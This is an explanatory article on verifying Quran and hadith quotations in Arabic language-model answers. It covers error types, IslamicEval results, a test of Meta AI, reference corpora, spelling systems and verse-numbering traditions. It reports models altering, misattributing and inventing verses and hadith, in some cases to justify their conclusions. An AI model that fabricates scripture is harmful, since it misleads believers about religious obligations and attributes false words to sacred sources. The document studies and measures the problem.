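# Checking Quran and Hadith Quotations in Arabic Language Model Answers

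## What does checking a Quran or hadith quotation involve?

The Quran is the scripture of Islam, and hadith are reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said, did or approved. Arabic speakers now ask large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, religious questions, and the models often answer with quotations from both. Some of these quotations are exact. In others, a word differs from the source, the verse number is wrong, or the whole passage is made up.

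Computer scientists call all such errors hallucination. *IslamicEval 2025* (Mubarak, Malhas and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination as text that appears plausible but is factually incorrect or fabricated. The paper reports on the first shared task on the problem, a research competition in which teams run their systems on the same data. Checking a quotation means comparing its wording and reference with a trusted digital copy of the source, called the reference corpus, and deciding whether they match.

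### The Quran and the hadith

The Quran has 114 chapters, or surahs, each made up of numbered verses, or ayahs. The shortest surah has three ayahs and the longest, al-Baqarah, has 286. A reference gives the surah first and then the ayah, so 2:255 means verse 255 of al-Baqarah. A common count is 6,236 verses in total, which is a small text for a computer. The text is also fixed, so a sentence is either in it or not. *A Corpus-Aligned Uthmani-to-Standard Quranic Word Mapping and a Deterministic Recitation Validator* (Elnawasany, 2026) describes two spelling systems in use for the same words, so two copies of a verse can be spelled differently and still have the same wording.

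Arabic letters mostly stand for consonants and long vowels. Small marks above and below the letters, called diacritics, show short vowels, doubled consonants and other features of pronunciation. Most modern Arabic writing leaves these marks out, but printed Qurans include them because people recite from the page and have to get every vowel right.

A hadith has two parts. The isnad is the chain of narrators (one person heard from another, who heard from a third, that the Prophet said something), and the matn is the report itself. Early Muslim scholars gathered hadith into collections, and Sunni Muslims treat six of these, the Six Books, as the most authoritative. Sahih al-Bukhari and Sahih Muslim are the best known. *IslamicMMLU* (2026), which tests language models on Islam, removes the isnad from questions about which collection a hadith belongs to, because a model could otherwise guess the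 answer from the narrators' names.

Unlike the Quran, hadith have no single fixed text. One saying can reach two collectors through different narrators in slightly different words, and both versions can be authentic. Scholars also grade hadith by reliability, from authentic down to fabricated, where "fabricated" means that someone falsely attributed the saying to the Prophet. A language model can quote such a hadith word for word. In quotation checking, however, a "fabricated" quotation is text that has no matching source.

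### Why the exact wording matters

Muslims regard the Quran as the word of God, in Arabic, so even a faithful paraphrase is not the Quran. *TCE at IslamicEval 2025* (ElKoumy, Allam and colleagues, 2025) notes that people have preserved and recited these texts word for word for centuries, and that one wrong diacritic can change the meaning entirely. Hadith also matter practically, because Muslims cite them as evidence for how to worship and live. *Ansari* (2026), a paper on an Islamic assistant of the same name, argues that wording and attribution matter as much as the gist, and that a model that invents a hadith "manufactures religious authority".

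Egypt's Dar al-Ifta, the state body that issues religious rulings, ruled that Muslims may not rely entirely on applications such as ChatGPT to explain the Quran, according to Sada El-Balad's *هل يجوز الاعتماد على برامج الذكاء الاصطناعي في تفسير القرآن؟*. It said that protecting the Quran means attributing nothing to it or to Islamic law that qualified scholars have not established, but accepted that such applications can help people find general information. In Gulf News' *Can Muslims use AI to interpret holy Quran?*, Dr Ayyad, the country's Grand Mufti, says the guidance should shield the Quran from conjecture. The ruling concerns interpretation, and neither report mentions a misquoted verse, but a rule against attributing unverified meanings to the Quran would presumably apply at least as strictly to unverified words.

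In April 2025 the Muslim Council of Britain, an umbrella organisation for British Muslim groups, posted a Friday sermon that attributed the words "and the believing men and women thought good of Allah" to Quran 33:10, which does not contain them. The council deleted the sermon and issued an apology that appeared to concede that AI had played a part, but it declined to say exactly what had happened (Imran, 2025, *AI has ‘revolutionised’ Islamic learning. Is it coming for scholars next?*). Eric Atwell, a computer scientist at the University of Leeds, has supervised doctoral research on answering questions from the Quran and hadith since 2010. His group recognised from the start that Muslims would not accept a program that could get the Quran wrong.

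### How a language model comes to misquote

A language model learns by predicting what comes next in a very large body of text. Training produces numerical weights that capture which words tend to follow which, and in what contexts. The model has no copy of the Quran to look up. It produces a verse one word or part of a word at a time, choosing each from the likely continuations of the text so far. When thousands of web pages repeat a verse, the most likely continuation is usually the correct one, so the quotation is usually exact. The patterns are weaker for a rare hadith, so errors are more likely. Many verses also share phrases, so a quotation can begin in one verse and switch to another, or continue in the general style of scripture with words that scripture does not contain.

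A model produces correct and incorrect quotations by the same procedure, so the incorrect ones look no different. IslamicEval's *When a model quotes scripture, is it telling the truth?*, by the organisers of the competition's second edition, notes that a fabricated verse can read as entirely natural. *Detecting Hallucinations and Recovering Verified Answers in Arabic Islamic Question Answering* (2026) adds that a model can make false statements fluently, consistently and with high apparent certainty. Asking the model twice, or asking whether it is sure, therefore does little to show whether a quotation is correct. Some assistants fetch the source text before they answer, which changes the likelihood of an error. When a model works from its weights alone, the only reliable check is to compare the quotation with the source.

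### The kinds of error

A changed word can be a very small thing. The web page for the 2025 competition's *subtask 1* works through a model's answer about who knows the unseen. The answer contains this hadith:

مفاتح الغيب خمس لا يعلمهن إلا الله

The source has:

مفاتح الغيب خمس لا يعلمها إلا الله

Both mean "The keys of the unseen are five; no one knows them but God." They differ only in the ending for "them", which is *-hunna* in the answer and *-hā* in the source. The organisers count this as an error. But ElKoumy and colleagues, who entered the competition, accepted minor variations in a matn because authentic versions of a saying differ, and required word-for-word agreement only for the Quran.

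The word يَعْلَمُ (*yaʿlamu*, "knows") occurs in a genuine verse that the same answer quotes. Changing the diacritic for its first vowel from *a* to *u* makes it *yuʿlamu*, "is known". The letters are the same, but readers can no longer tell from the sentence who knows what. Under the rules that Mubarak and colleagues gave their annotators, a single wrong diacritic makes a quotation incorrect, but a missing one does not. A model therefore runs less risk of error by leaving out all short vowels than by writing them.

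Leaving words out can do more damage than changing them. Verse 4:43 tells believers not to approach prayer while drunk, but if the quotation stops after "prayer", it forbids praying altogether. The annotation rules treat any incomplete verse or hadith as an error. This is stricter than ordinary usage, since people often quote part of a verse, and the organisers' own worked example does not quite follow the rule. The genuine verse in that example is 27:65. The answer omits its final clause, which says that people do not know when they will be raised from the dead, but the organisers still mark the quotation as correct.

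An answer can also run two verses together. Al-Kawthar, surah 108, has three short ayahs. An answer that merged the first two and labelled the result 108:1 would misstate the verse, even though every word was genuine. Quoting neighbouring verses together is normal, but presenting them as one verse is an error, and so is joining verses that are not adjacent. Joined verses are also awkward for software to handle. In *HUMAIN at IslamicEval 2025 Shared Task 1*, Omayrah, Alkhereyf and colleagues (2025) had to add a separate scoring step for consecutive verses that arrive as one string with no separator.

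Sometimes a quotation has the right text but the wrong reference, such as the words of 2:255 labelled as 2:256. A check that looks only at wording will miss this error, which is called misattribution. *Visual Sanad* (2026) tests for it in English by showing a model an image of a Quran quotation with a reference and asking whether the two match. With hadith, the error may be in the narrator or the collection. Often there is no reference to check. *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* (2026) found that missing hadith numbers and vague openings such as "The Prophet said" were considerably more common in AI answers than outright fabrication.

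Some quotations are invented. The answer about the unseen also presents as a verse a passage that opens وَمَا كَانَ لِسْلَيْمَنَ نَفَقَةُ, roughly "and Solomon had no expenditure". The passage is not in the Quran, and the organisers found no clear correction for it. Its opening makes little sense, but a reader who skims would notice nothing odd in the second half. That half mentions the unseen of the heavens and the earth, in words it shares with the genuine verse in the same answer, and closes with a phrase about God knowing what people do.

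There is no sharp line between a misquotation, which has a recognisable source, and a fabricated quotation. Omayrah and colleagues describe a nonsensical "verse" that shared little more than a couple of words with any real one. An annotator still marked it as correctable and supplied a replacement verse, though the team suggests that offering no correction might have been better. The British sermon is a similar case. The real 33:10 mentions what people thought about God at a moment of terror in battle. The wording alone doesn't show whether the false line is a distant and much more cheerful distortion of that verse or pure invention.

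### The four steps of a check

Checking a quotation involves the same steps whatever software is used, and a careful human reader with a printed Quran would do much the same.

1. Find the span, meaning the exact stretch of characters that the answer presents as a verse or hadith. Phrases such as "God Almighty said" or "narrated by al-Bukhari" help to locate it. The 2026 competition's *subtask 1* treats every citation as merely "claimed" at this point, since nobody yet knows whether it is accurate, and asks for separate labels on the ayah, the matn, the isnad and the claimed source.

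2. Identify the intended source. The answer's own reference is a clue, but it may be wrong or absent, so the search has to go by wording as well. The hadith about the keys of the unseen is easy to trace because nearly every word matches. The Solomon passage leads nowhere.

3. Compare the two texts. Al Adel, Soliman and colleagues (2025), in *BurhanAI at IslamicEval 2025 Shared Task*, look for an exact match first and turn to looser kinds of search only when that fails. The comparison has to ignore mere spelling differences and still catch a wrong vowel. References come last: in the 2026 competition's *subtask 2*, a system judges the isnad or claimed source only if the scripture itself is correct. In the organisers' example a model altered the words of a verse that it cited as al-Zumar 38, and the citation then drops out of the scoring.

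4. Correct or flag. If the intended source is clear, the system can put the standard text in place of the faulty one. If no source exists, it should say so. Rushdi, Khan and Akengin, in *When the Model Shouldn't Cite*, add abstention as a further option: they collect verdicts on each span from several language models and withhold judgement when the models disagree too much.

An error in an early step can cause errors in later ones. If the first step cuts the last word off a genuine verse, the third step will mark the quotation as incomplete and count this as the model's error. A quotation can also pass all four steps and still be irrelevant to the user's question. *Call for Participation* (Magdy, 2026), the announcement for the 2026 competition, lists checking relevance as a separate task from detection, verification and correction.

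## How often do language models misquote the Quran and hadith in Arabic?

The rate varies enormously from one model to the next. In the answers that Mubarak and colleagues collected for the 2025 competition, the best small model working from memory got about five verses in six right, and the worst got about nineteen in twenty wrong. The team put 251 questions on Islamic law, Quran interpretation and general teachings to six models, and told each to cite evidence from the Quran and hadith. Specialists in Islamic studies then marked every quotation as correct or incorrect. One of the six models could search a collection of texts before answering. The other five could not:

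| Model | Verses quoted | Verses correct | Hadith quoted | Hadith correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 1,104 | 84.06% | 654 | 59.33% |
| Gemma-2-9b, fine-tuned | 548 | 65.33% | 372 | 38.17% |
| Jais-13B | 151 | 41.72% | 83 | 26.51% |
| Qwen3-8B | 379 | 6.86% | 55 | 1.82% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 797 | 4.77% | 564 | 0.53% |

The number before the B in each name is the model's size in billions of weights. All five models are small and date from 2023 to 2025, so the table is a poor guide to the large chatbots of 2026. The top three had extra training for Arabic: ALLaM from Saudi Arabia, Jais from Abu Dhabi, and a Google Gemma model that the Fanar team in Qatar trained further. Qwen (from Alibaba) and Llama (from Meta) are general multilingual models. Size doesn't explain the difference between the two groups, since Jais is the largest of the five and came third. The obvious explanation is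 that the top three were trained on more Arabic religious text, but the five models differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

The percentages also don't show how many quotations each model gives. ALLaM had the best accuracy, but it gave about seven quotations per answer and so produced roughly 440 wrong ones, or nearly two per answer. Jais, whose answers averaged 46 words, produced only about 150 wrong quotations in total. Llama quoted often and inaccurately, with only three of its 564 hadith quotations correct.

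The annotators counted incomplete quotations as wrong, so a model that habitually quoted only the relevant half of a verse would score badly even if every word it quoted was correct. This probably accounts for some of the errors, but not most of them. A shortened verse can be corrected by giving the full verse, but the annotators found no valid correction for about two thirds of the wrong quotations in the competition's test data.

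The annotators did not have to check verse numbers or hadith references, so a genuine verse with a false number could pass as correct. Only one person annotated each answer. The team rechecked the development and test data several times, but had not yet released a revised version of the larger training set when the paper appeared.

### Tests of public chatbots

Al-Azhar, the Cairo mosque and university that many Sunni Muslims treat as an authority, runs an observatory that monitors extremism. In April 2025 the Egyptian newspaper El Watan reported the observatory's test of Meta AI, the assistant in WhatsApp and Facebook. The testers first asked for the verses that mention *riba*, or usury. Meta AI gave seven:

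- two had the right text and the right reference;
- two had the right text and a wrong reference;
- two had visibly altered text;
- one was not in the Quran at all, even in part.

The second request, for verses on the rules of prayer, went worse. Of 13 verses, one had genuine wording but the wrong reference (5:10 instead of 4:103). Another, 8:17, had the right text and reference but is about a battle. Meta AI had altered the other eleven, some of them beyond recognition. One of the milder cases reads:

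وإذا قمتم إلى الصلاة فاغسلوا وجوهكم وأرجلكم إلى الركبين

In Meta AI's version, believers must wash their faces before prayer, and their feet up to what looks like a misspelling of "the knees". The genuine verse, 5:6, has "ankles" and also includes the arms and the head. A beginner who followed Meta AI's version would skip half of the ritual washing.

The testers then asked about a person who falls asleep without praying the night prayer. The answer contained two altered verses and three hadith, all invented. Across the three requests, six of the 22 verses had the right wording, and only three of those six also had the right reference.

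Three requests to one assistant are too few to give a reliable rate. The observatory was also more lenient than the IslamicEval annotators. The two prayer verses whose wording it accepted are, as the newspaper prints them, only the opening parts of longer verses, so both would be wrong under the competition's rules.

*Large Language Models (LLMs) are hallucinating in Arabic about the Quran* (2025), a series of blog posts, describes similar errors in other chatbots. The author asked for Arabic verses about misinformation, and ChatGPT-4o misquoted them much as Google's Gemini had. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, answered the first prompt without inventing any verses, but the author judged its results no better overall. The author was looking for counterexamples to the belief that chatbots answer without error, so the posts don't show how often chatbots misquote or invent verses.

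A model may also be more prone to invent a verse when its conclusion needs support. *Detecting Hallucinations and Recovering Verified Answers in Arabic Islamic Question Answering* reports that when Bouchekif and colleagues tested models on Islamic inheritance law, some models, particularly open-source ones, made up verses to justify their answers.

### Measurements on newer models

The Quran Validator leaderboard, which Yazin Alirhayim built on software of the same name, is a live public ranking of how well language models quote the Quran. According to Packagist's *quran-validator* entry, which documents a version of that software in another programming language, the leaderboard checks whether both the text and the reference are correct. It therefore covers the misattributions that the 2025 annotators left out, but it does not cover hadith.

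The *quran-validator* software works without human annotators. According to its Pkg Stats entry, it supplies an instruction for the model to wrap each quotation in a tag with the surah and verse number. A program then compares the tagged words with a stored copy of the Quran and reports the match as exact, exact after diacritics are removed, partial, or similar.

A model's score depends on which matches the test counts as correct. A test that ignores diacritics will pass a verse with a wrong vowel, and one that accepts partial matches will pass half a verse. The IslamicEval annotators treated both as errors, so percentages from automatic tests may not be comparable with those in the table above.

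*Evaluating an AI Model's Qur'anic Recall and Citation* (Maragha, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5 with a complete copy of the Quran supplied, so its scores measure how well the model looks up verses, not how well it remembers them. The model scored a perfect 1.00 when given the first four Arabic words of a verse and asked for the whole verse, and 0.97 when asked to name the surah and ayah of an Arabic text. Maragha also distinguishes "grounded" tests like these from "closed-book" tests, which rely on the model's memory.

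### Recognising a verse and reproducing it

Much more data is available on whether models can recognise the right verse among several options. *IslamicMMLU* tested 26 models, accessed between December 2025 and March 2026, on 10,013 multiple-choice questions in Arabic, of which 2,013 concern the Quran. About half of the Quran questions give a surah and verse number and ask for the matching text. The wrong options include the most similar verse elsewhere in the Quran and a verse two places away. Sometimes the right answer is that the surah has no such verse. Most of the other Quran questions quote a verse and ask for its surah, and a few ask how many verses a surah has.

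Guessing would score 25%. GPT-3.5-turbo, an old OpenAI model, scored 32.4%, GPT-4o 71.3%, Claude Opus 4.5 94.6%, GPT-5 98.0% and Google's Gemini 3 Flash 99.3%. *Ansari* reports 99.5% for its own assistant, which looks passages up, so the best model working from memory does almost as well on this test.

Good quotation records do not establish that the leading models now quote the Quran almost perfectly. ALLaM-7B had the best record of the five models in the table, at 84%, but it scored only 43.2% on the Quran questions of *IslamicMMLU*. On the questions that give a verse number and ask for the text, it scored 31.2%, barely better than guessing.

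There are two likely reasons. First, a model can learn the words of a verse thoroughly without learning its number. Consistent with this, *Benchmarking Generative AI on Quranic Knowledge* reports that Fanar-1-9B, another small Arabic model, identified the correct verse on the first try in only 15.6% of cases. Second, a model that has to cite evidence can choose which verses to quote, and presumably chooses famous ones that it has seen thousands of times. *IslamicMMLU* specifies the verses instead, and most of its Quran questions use verses that the team deliberately picked because they closely resemble others.

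Multiple-choice tests can also overstate how accurately a model quotes, because the question supplies the correct wording and the model only has to pick it out. GPT-4o, which misquoted verses in the blog series, picked out genuine Quranic text from a set of options 94.86% of the time in the tests that *OpenAI Evals PR* describes. *IslamicMMLU* warns that multiple choice measures recognition rather than generation. It also strips the diacritics from its questions, so a model could score 100% without knowing any of the short vowels.

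Still, the recognition scores probably show that models are improving. In the English-language image test from *Visual Sanad*, GPT-4o accepted 14.9% of the invalid citations. GPT-5.5 accepted none, and its only mistake in 2,400 images was to reject a valid one. To match texts to references this reliably, it must have learned a great deal about the Quran, so it probably misquotes verses less often than the small models of 2025. But these scores don't measure how often it misquotes them in Arabic, with full vowels and no options to choose from.

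### Why hadith fare worse than verses

All five models in the table quoted hadith less accurately than verses. The gap was about 25 percentage points for ALLaM, 27 for the Gemma model and 15 for Jais. It was only four or five points for Qwen and Llama, but their accuracy on verses was already low. Llama's success rate was still nine times higher for verses than for hadith.

The hadith scores in *IslamicMMLU* are no evidence that models quote hadith well, because none of its hadith questions asks for a whole hadith. Of the 26 models tested, 16 scored higher on hadith than on the Quran, and ALLaM got 70.9% on hadith, far above its Quran score. But the two sets of questions test different things. One type of hadith question asks which chapter of a collection a report belongs to, such as Prayer or Fasting, which a model can often work out from the subject. ALLaM got 86.3% of those right. Another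 type asks for a missing word, with synonyms as the wrong options.

The gap in quotation accuracy between the Quran and hadith has been measured, but its cause is still conjecture. Mubarak and colleagues attribute it to the Quran being compact and standardised, while the hadith collections are far larger and more variable. This is plausible, since a rare hadith appears less often in training data and a model may blend the different authentic wordings of a saying. But they did not test either idea, for instance by checking whether models do better on hadith that appear more often online.

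Longer quotations may also be more likely to contain errors. If a model got each word right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it would reproduce a ten-word verse perfectly in about 90% of attempts, but a 60-word hadith in only about 55%. Real errors aren't independent, so this is only an illustration. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a collection of Arabic answers with their errors marked, provides weak evidence that length matters. Answers of up to five words contained false statements 20.2% of the time, compared with 59.3% for answers of 16 to 30 words. However, the rate did not rise steadily with length, and the figures are for whole answers rather than quotations.

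Part of the gap may come from the strict marking of shortened quotations, because a long hadith is more likely to be shortened than a verse. The annotators also checked hadith against the Six Books. If they accepted only those collections, they could have marked a genuine hadith from another collection as wrong.

The web contains many false hadith that a model could learn. *Fabricating Holiness* (2025) mentions a dataset with about 2,400 fabricated hadith that researchers gathered from Islamic websites. Researchers could measure how often models repeat these forgeries by checking hadith in the models' answers against such a dataset.

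## Which Quran text and verse numbering count as the standard?

Most Quran software relies on one edition, the Medina Mushaf, though no authority sets a standard text for all Muslims. A mushaf is a written copy of the Quran, and Saudi Arabia prints this one in Medina. It has 6,236 numbered verses and follows the way of reciting the Quran called Hafs from Asim. A verse copied from a Quran printed in Morocco can differ from the Medina text in wording and verse number and still be genuine.

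### The Medina Mushaf and its digital copies

The King Fahd Complex, a state printing house, publishes the Medina Mushaf. King Fahd founded the complex by decree in 1982, and the Minister of Islamic Affairs supervises it. *Challenging the Cairo Edition* (Bruckmayr, 2024) reports that by 2019 the complex could print about 18 million copies a year, and that every visiting pilgrim receives one. The Syrian calligrapher Uthman Taha handwrote the Mushaf's text, following a 1952 Cairo edition very closely. The two editions have only three known spelling differences: the position of a hamza (the sign for a glottal stop) in 2:72 and in 2:264, and a silent letter *n* in 73:20.

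According to the King Fahd Complex's *Main Organizational Divisions*, the scholars on the committee that reviews the text must agree on every step, settle disputes using earlier scholarly works and leave out personal opinion. The complex also offers programmers the text in common database and document formats, along with the fonts needed to display it, according to *King Fahd Glorious Qur'an Printing Complex Provides a Platform*.

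Many researchers use Tanzil instead, an independent project that Hamid Zarrabi-Zadeh founded and that volunteers run on donations. Tanzil began in 2007, when the Quran texts on most websites were full of typing errors. One of its examples is 68:38, which tells the Prophet's opponents, with heavy irony, that they will have whatever they choose:

إِنَّ لَكُمْ فِيهِ لَمَا تَخَيَّرُونَ

Google's top result at the time ended in يَتَخَيَّرُونَ ("they choose") instead of "you choose". A checker using this text would have rejected the correct verse and approved the wrong one.

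Tanzil's team checked its own text in three steps. First, they gathered Quran texts from several sources, and a program converted these to a common form and compared them to extract a core text. Then a second program tested the core text against rules of grammar and recitation. Finally, people compared the result with the Medina Mushaf, using a checksum (a number used to detect accidental changes) for each letter and diacritic. Tanzil's *Credits* names twelve people who did this comparison. The project says it has received no reports of typos since it released the text in 2008.

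Tanzil's terms let anyone copy the text and use it in a website or application, but not change it. Developers must credit Tanzil and link to its site so that readers can follow any updates. The ban on changes affects checkers because they usually simplify a text before comparing it. It is safest to leave Tanzil's file intact, simplify a separate working copy, and show users only the original wording. Tanzil also describes its resources as available for non-commercial purposes, which matters for paid products.

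Tanzil copied the King Fahd Complex's edition, so the choice between them is mostly technical. Abdelfttah, Khalil and Abbas (2026), in *Automatic Pronunciation Error Detection and Correction of the Holy Quran's Learners*, chose Tanzil because it uses standard characters, comes in both spelling systems and rarely changes. They found the complex's digital text less stable. The version numbers are consistent with that, since Tanzil released version 1.1 of its text in February 2021, while *Quran Data KFGQPC*, an unofficial copy of the complex's files from 2024, lists its main Hafs font at version 18. A font can change without the text changing, but the complex's text needs the matching font to display properly.

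The Quranic Universal Library (QUL) is a collection of Quran texts, translations and recordings from many outside sources. Tarteel, the organisation behind it, warns that this material may contain errors, so QUL is better thought of as a distributor than as an authority. Tarteel relies on users to report errors and emails people who have downloaded a file when it changes, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Licences differ between files. The *quran-validator* software uses two texts from QUL, one in the traditional spelling and a simplified one for matching, according to Packagist.

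The annotators for the 2025 IslamicEval competition looked up verses on King Saud University's Quran website, which is meant for people to read and search. Tanzil, QUL and the King Fahd Complex, by contrast, supply files that a program can load.

These sources are not independent of each other. QUL includes the King Fahd Complex's own text, and Tarteel credits Tanzil with the text behind most digital Islamic projects. If two of them agree on a verse, that is good evidence that nobody has miscopied the Medina Mushaf, but it provides no evidence about Qurans that follow a different reading.

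### Two spellings of the same words

Printed Qurans use an old spelling called Uthmani script, named after Uthman, the third caliph, under whom scribes produced the first standard copies. Modern Arabic uses standard spelling, also called Imla'i or "simple". Tanzil's *Quran Text Types* lists two Uthmani editions and four simple ones. The editions range from texts with every mark to "Simple Clean", which has no diacritics and is meant for searching.

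The word "Quran" shows the difference. In 73:4, it is written ٱلۡقُرۡءَانَ in the King Fahd Complex's text, which QUL distributes as Tarteel's *QPC Hafs script*, and الْقُرْآنَ in Tarteel's *Imlaei Script*. Readers pronounce both the same way, but the first has a hamza followed by an alef where the second has a single combined letter, and the small marks over the consonants have different shapes. A program that compares characters therefore treats them as different words.

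A small alef written above another letter causes more trouble. It stands for a long *a* and is U+0670 in Unicode, the international system that gives every character a number. Standard spelling often replaces it with a full-sized alef, as in *al-kāfirīn*, "the disbelievers". But *al-raḥmān*, "the Merciful", has no full-sized alef for its long *a* in either spelling. Elnawasany compared the two spellings across the whole Quran and listed 2,290 different words with the small alef. Standard spelling has a full alef in 1,335 of them and nothing in its place in 362, and the rest differ in other ways as well. A program therefore can't convert one spelling to the other by always expanding the small alef or always deleting it.

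The two systems also divide words differently. In 20:94, where Aaron calls Moses "son of my mother", Abdelfttah and colleagues give the phrase as three words in standard spelling, يا ابن ام, and as one in Uthmani, يبنؤم. Elnawasany found 423 verses in which the word counts differ.

The choice of spelling affects any system that refers to individual words by number. *QuranMorph* (Akra, Hammouda and Jarrar, 2025) labels each word with its surah, verse and position, so 1:1:1 is the first word of the Quran. In 20:94, the position number of every word after "son of my mother" is two higher in standard spelling than in Uthmani spelling. A checker that reports "word 5 is wrong" therefore has to specify which spelling it used to count the words.

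Even two Uthmani texts can contain different characters. Arabic marks some word endings with a doubled vowel sign called tanween, and the Medina Mushaf staggers its two strokes before certain letters to guide pronunciation. Tanzil's *Uthmani* explains that the project encodes staggered tanween as ordinary tanween, for lack of a standard character. Quran Academy's *Quran text*, which is derived from Tanzil's, uses separate characters for the staggered forms and a different character for the letter *y*. These differences don't change any word of the Quran, but a checker has to remove them before it compares texts.

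### Genuine readings that look like errors

Muslims recognise several ways of reciting the Quran, each named after an early teacher and someone who transmitted that teacher's reading. Hafs transmitted the reading of Asim, who taught in Kufa, Iraq, and Warsh transmitted the reading of Nafi, who taught in Medina. Most differences between readings concern pronunciation, but some change a word or its grammatical form.

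Hafs is by far the most widespread reading. According to *Quran Data KFGQPC*, people recite Warsh in the Maghreb and in West and Central Africa, Qalun in Libya, Tunisia and parts of Mauritania, and al-Duri in Sudan and East Africa. Many of these people speak Arabic and could ask a chatbot about a verse as it appears in the reading they use.

The best-known example comes from the first surah, al-Fatiha, which Muslims recite in every prayer. In the Hafs reading, 1:4 is:

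مالكِ يومِ الدِّينِ

The Hafs reading has *māliki yawmi d-dīn*, "Master of the Day of Judgement". Warsh has *maliki*, with a short first vowel, which means "King". Both readings are genuine and describe God. In standard spelling, the Hafs word has an alef that the Warsh word lacks, so a checker that uses only the Hafs text would report a correct Warsh quotation as a misquotation with a missing letter.

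In Uthmani script, the long vowel in this word is written only as a small superscript alef. If a program deletes that character as a minor mark, the Hafs and Warsh words become identical, and the program accepts the Warsh reading without recognising it. It would also accept a Hafs quotation that had lost its long vowel by mistake.

Most digital resources cover only Hafs. All the Arabic texts in QUL follow it, and so does Tanzil, as Tanzil's *Medina Mushaf* confirms. The main exception is the King Fahd Complex, which has editions in eight readings by Bruckmayr's count, all also available digitally. A developer could therefore load Warsh for users in Morocco or al-Duri for users in Sudan. Elnawasany's list of word pairs would need a new comparison for Warsh.

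Developers need to be careful where they get these texts. *Quran Data KFGQPC* describes al-Bazzi and Qunbul as transmitters from Abu Amr of Basra, but they transmitted the reading of Ibn Kathir of Mecca. The files may still be accurate copies, but a checker that repeated the description would give users false information about a correct verse.

Accepting every recognised reading also makes a checker more lenient. Suppose a model quotes a long verse in the Hafs reading but drops one alef, and the result matches Warsh at that word. Most Quran text online is probably Hafs, so a slip is more likely than a deliberate choice of reading. A reasonable rule would be to accept a variant only if the entire quotation fits one reading, and to tell the user which one. This rule doesn't help much for a verse as short as 1:4, because one word is a third of the verse.

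### How many verses are there?

Early Muslim scholars agreed far more on the Quran's text than on where its verses end. *Ayet Sayımının Yazma Mushafların Bölgesel Köken Tespitinde Rolü* (Genan, 2026) lists six traditional counting systems: two from Medina and one each from Mecca, Basra, Kufa and Damascus. Some accounts add a seventh, from Homs in Syria. Teachers passed on a verse count together with a reading, so a Quran in the Hafs reading normally has the Kufan count and one in the Warsh reading normally has a Medinan count.

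The regional verse totals are close. SeekersGuidance's *Why Are There Differences in the Number of Verses among Quranic Chapters?* quotes a classical summary that gives 6,236 for Kufa, 6,220 for Mecca and 6,205 for Basra. The first Medinan count has 6,217, and the later one has 6,214 or 6,210, depending on the authority. A higher total doesn't mean more text. For example, SeekersGuidance's *What Is the Total Number of Words, Verses, and Letters* notes that Kufan reciters count the opening phrase of surah 38 as a verse, while others join it to the words that follow.

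The Kufan count is the standard because it is widely used, and scholars can still dispute its merits. Farrin (2019), in *The Verse Numbering Systems of the Qur'an*, compared seven systems and favoured the first Medinan count. Early manuscripts also don't always follow the regional labels. Genan found that a Quran donated to the Umayyad Mosque in Damascus in 873–874 uses the Damascene count. Another from the same region and century fits the Basran count completely, and a third Quran fits it at about 82%.

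The disagreement that affects most people is over the basmala, the formula "In the name of God, the Merciful, the Compassionate":

بِسْمِ ٱللَّهِ ٱلرَّحْمَٰنِ ٱلرَّحِيمِ

It stands at the head of every surah except the ninth. In the Kufan count it is a numbered verse only in al-Fatiha, where it is 1:1. Al-Tanzil's *The Verse Terminals al Kamil*, a manual on verse endings that is separate from the Tanzil project, relates a report from the Prophet's wife Umm Salamah that he counted it as the first verse. Qurans in the Warsh reading leave it unnumbered, as Answering Islam, a Christian polemical site, points out. They still reach seven verses in al-Fatiha, because they divide the last one in two:

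| Text of al-Fatiha | Kufan count (Hafs) | Medinan count (Warsh) |
|---|---|---|
| In the name of God, the Merciful, the Compassionate | 1 | unnumbered |
| Praise belongs to God, Lord of the worlds | 2 | 1 |
| The Merciful, the Compassionate | 3 | 2 |
| Master (or King) of the Day of Judgement | 4 | 3 |
| You alone we worship, and You alone we ask for help | 5 | 4 |
| Guide us to the straight path | 6 | 5 |
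| The path of those You have blessed | 7, first part | 6 |
| Not of those who incur anger, nor of those who go astray | 7, second part | 7 |

Both columns end at seven, so checking the total wouldn't reveal that every reference from the second line to the sixth is off by one.

Printed editions also differ in verse numbering. According to *kufi verse numbering* (2019), a blog post on printed Qurans, Indian editions used to split both 4:173 and 6:73 into two verses. Each split raises every later verse number in the surah by one, so verse 6:151 in the Medina Mushaf would be 6:152.

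Gustav Flügel's 1834 edition of the Quran, which many European translators followed, has its own verse numbering. Bruckmayr had to deal with this numbering when preparing a new edition of a German handbook on Islamic doctrine, because the handbook's hundreds of Quran citations followed it. A language model trained on old books could well have learned some of Flügel's verse numbers along with the modern ones.

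Akra and colleagues report 6,235 verses in their corpus, one fewer than the Kufan count, and don't explain the difference. Before relying on any Quran file, a developer should check the number of verses in each surah against a printed Medina Mushaf.

### Checking a reference

Checking a reference such as 112:1 means checking that the verse exists and that it contains the quoted words. The first check is easy. For example, Surah 108 has only three verses, so a reference to 108:4 must be wrong. For the second, the program fetches the verse and compares its words with the quotation. The *quran-validator* software does this for single verses and for ranges such as 112:1-4. If the words don't match, it returns the expected text and the place where the two differ.

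If a quotation doesn't match the cited verse, the program should search the rest of the Quran before classifying the error. Finding the words in another verse suggests a misattribution, while finding no match suggests that the quotation was altered or invented.

This procedure can report false errors when an answer quotes another reading. For example, an answer might give "King of the Day of Judgement" in Arabic and cite al-Fatiha, verse 3, which is correct for a Warsh Quran. The checker fetches 1:3 from the Medina Mushaf and finds "The Merciful, the Compassionate". It then searches for the quoted words, finds a near match at 1:4, and wrongly reports an incorrect verse number and an altered word.

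A checker could avoid this by storing a table that converts between counts. Interpreting a mismatch is harder, because a single reference that is off by one could come from a different edition or be a mistake. If an answer has several references and they all fit the Medinan count, a different edition is the likelier explanation, but if only one is off and the rest fit the Kufan count, it's probably a mistake. The checker could also name the edition in its finding, as in "1:4 in the Medina Mushaf", so that the finding is true whichever Quran the user owns.

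The basmala needs its own rule because people often recite or copy it before the first verse of a surah. If an answer quotes 112:1 with the basmala in front, a strict comparison will find four extra words unless the program removes them first. When the basmala appears alone, a program that searches by wording will label it 1:1, though the writer may have meant the opening of another surah. The same words also occur inside 27:30, in a letter from Solomon.

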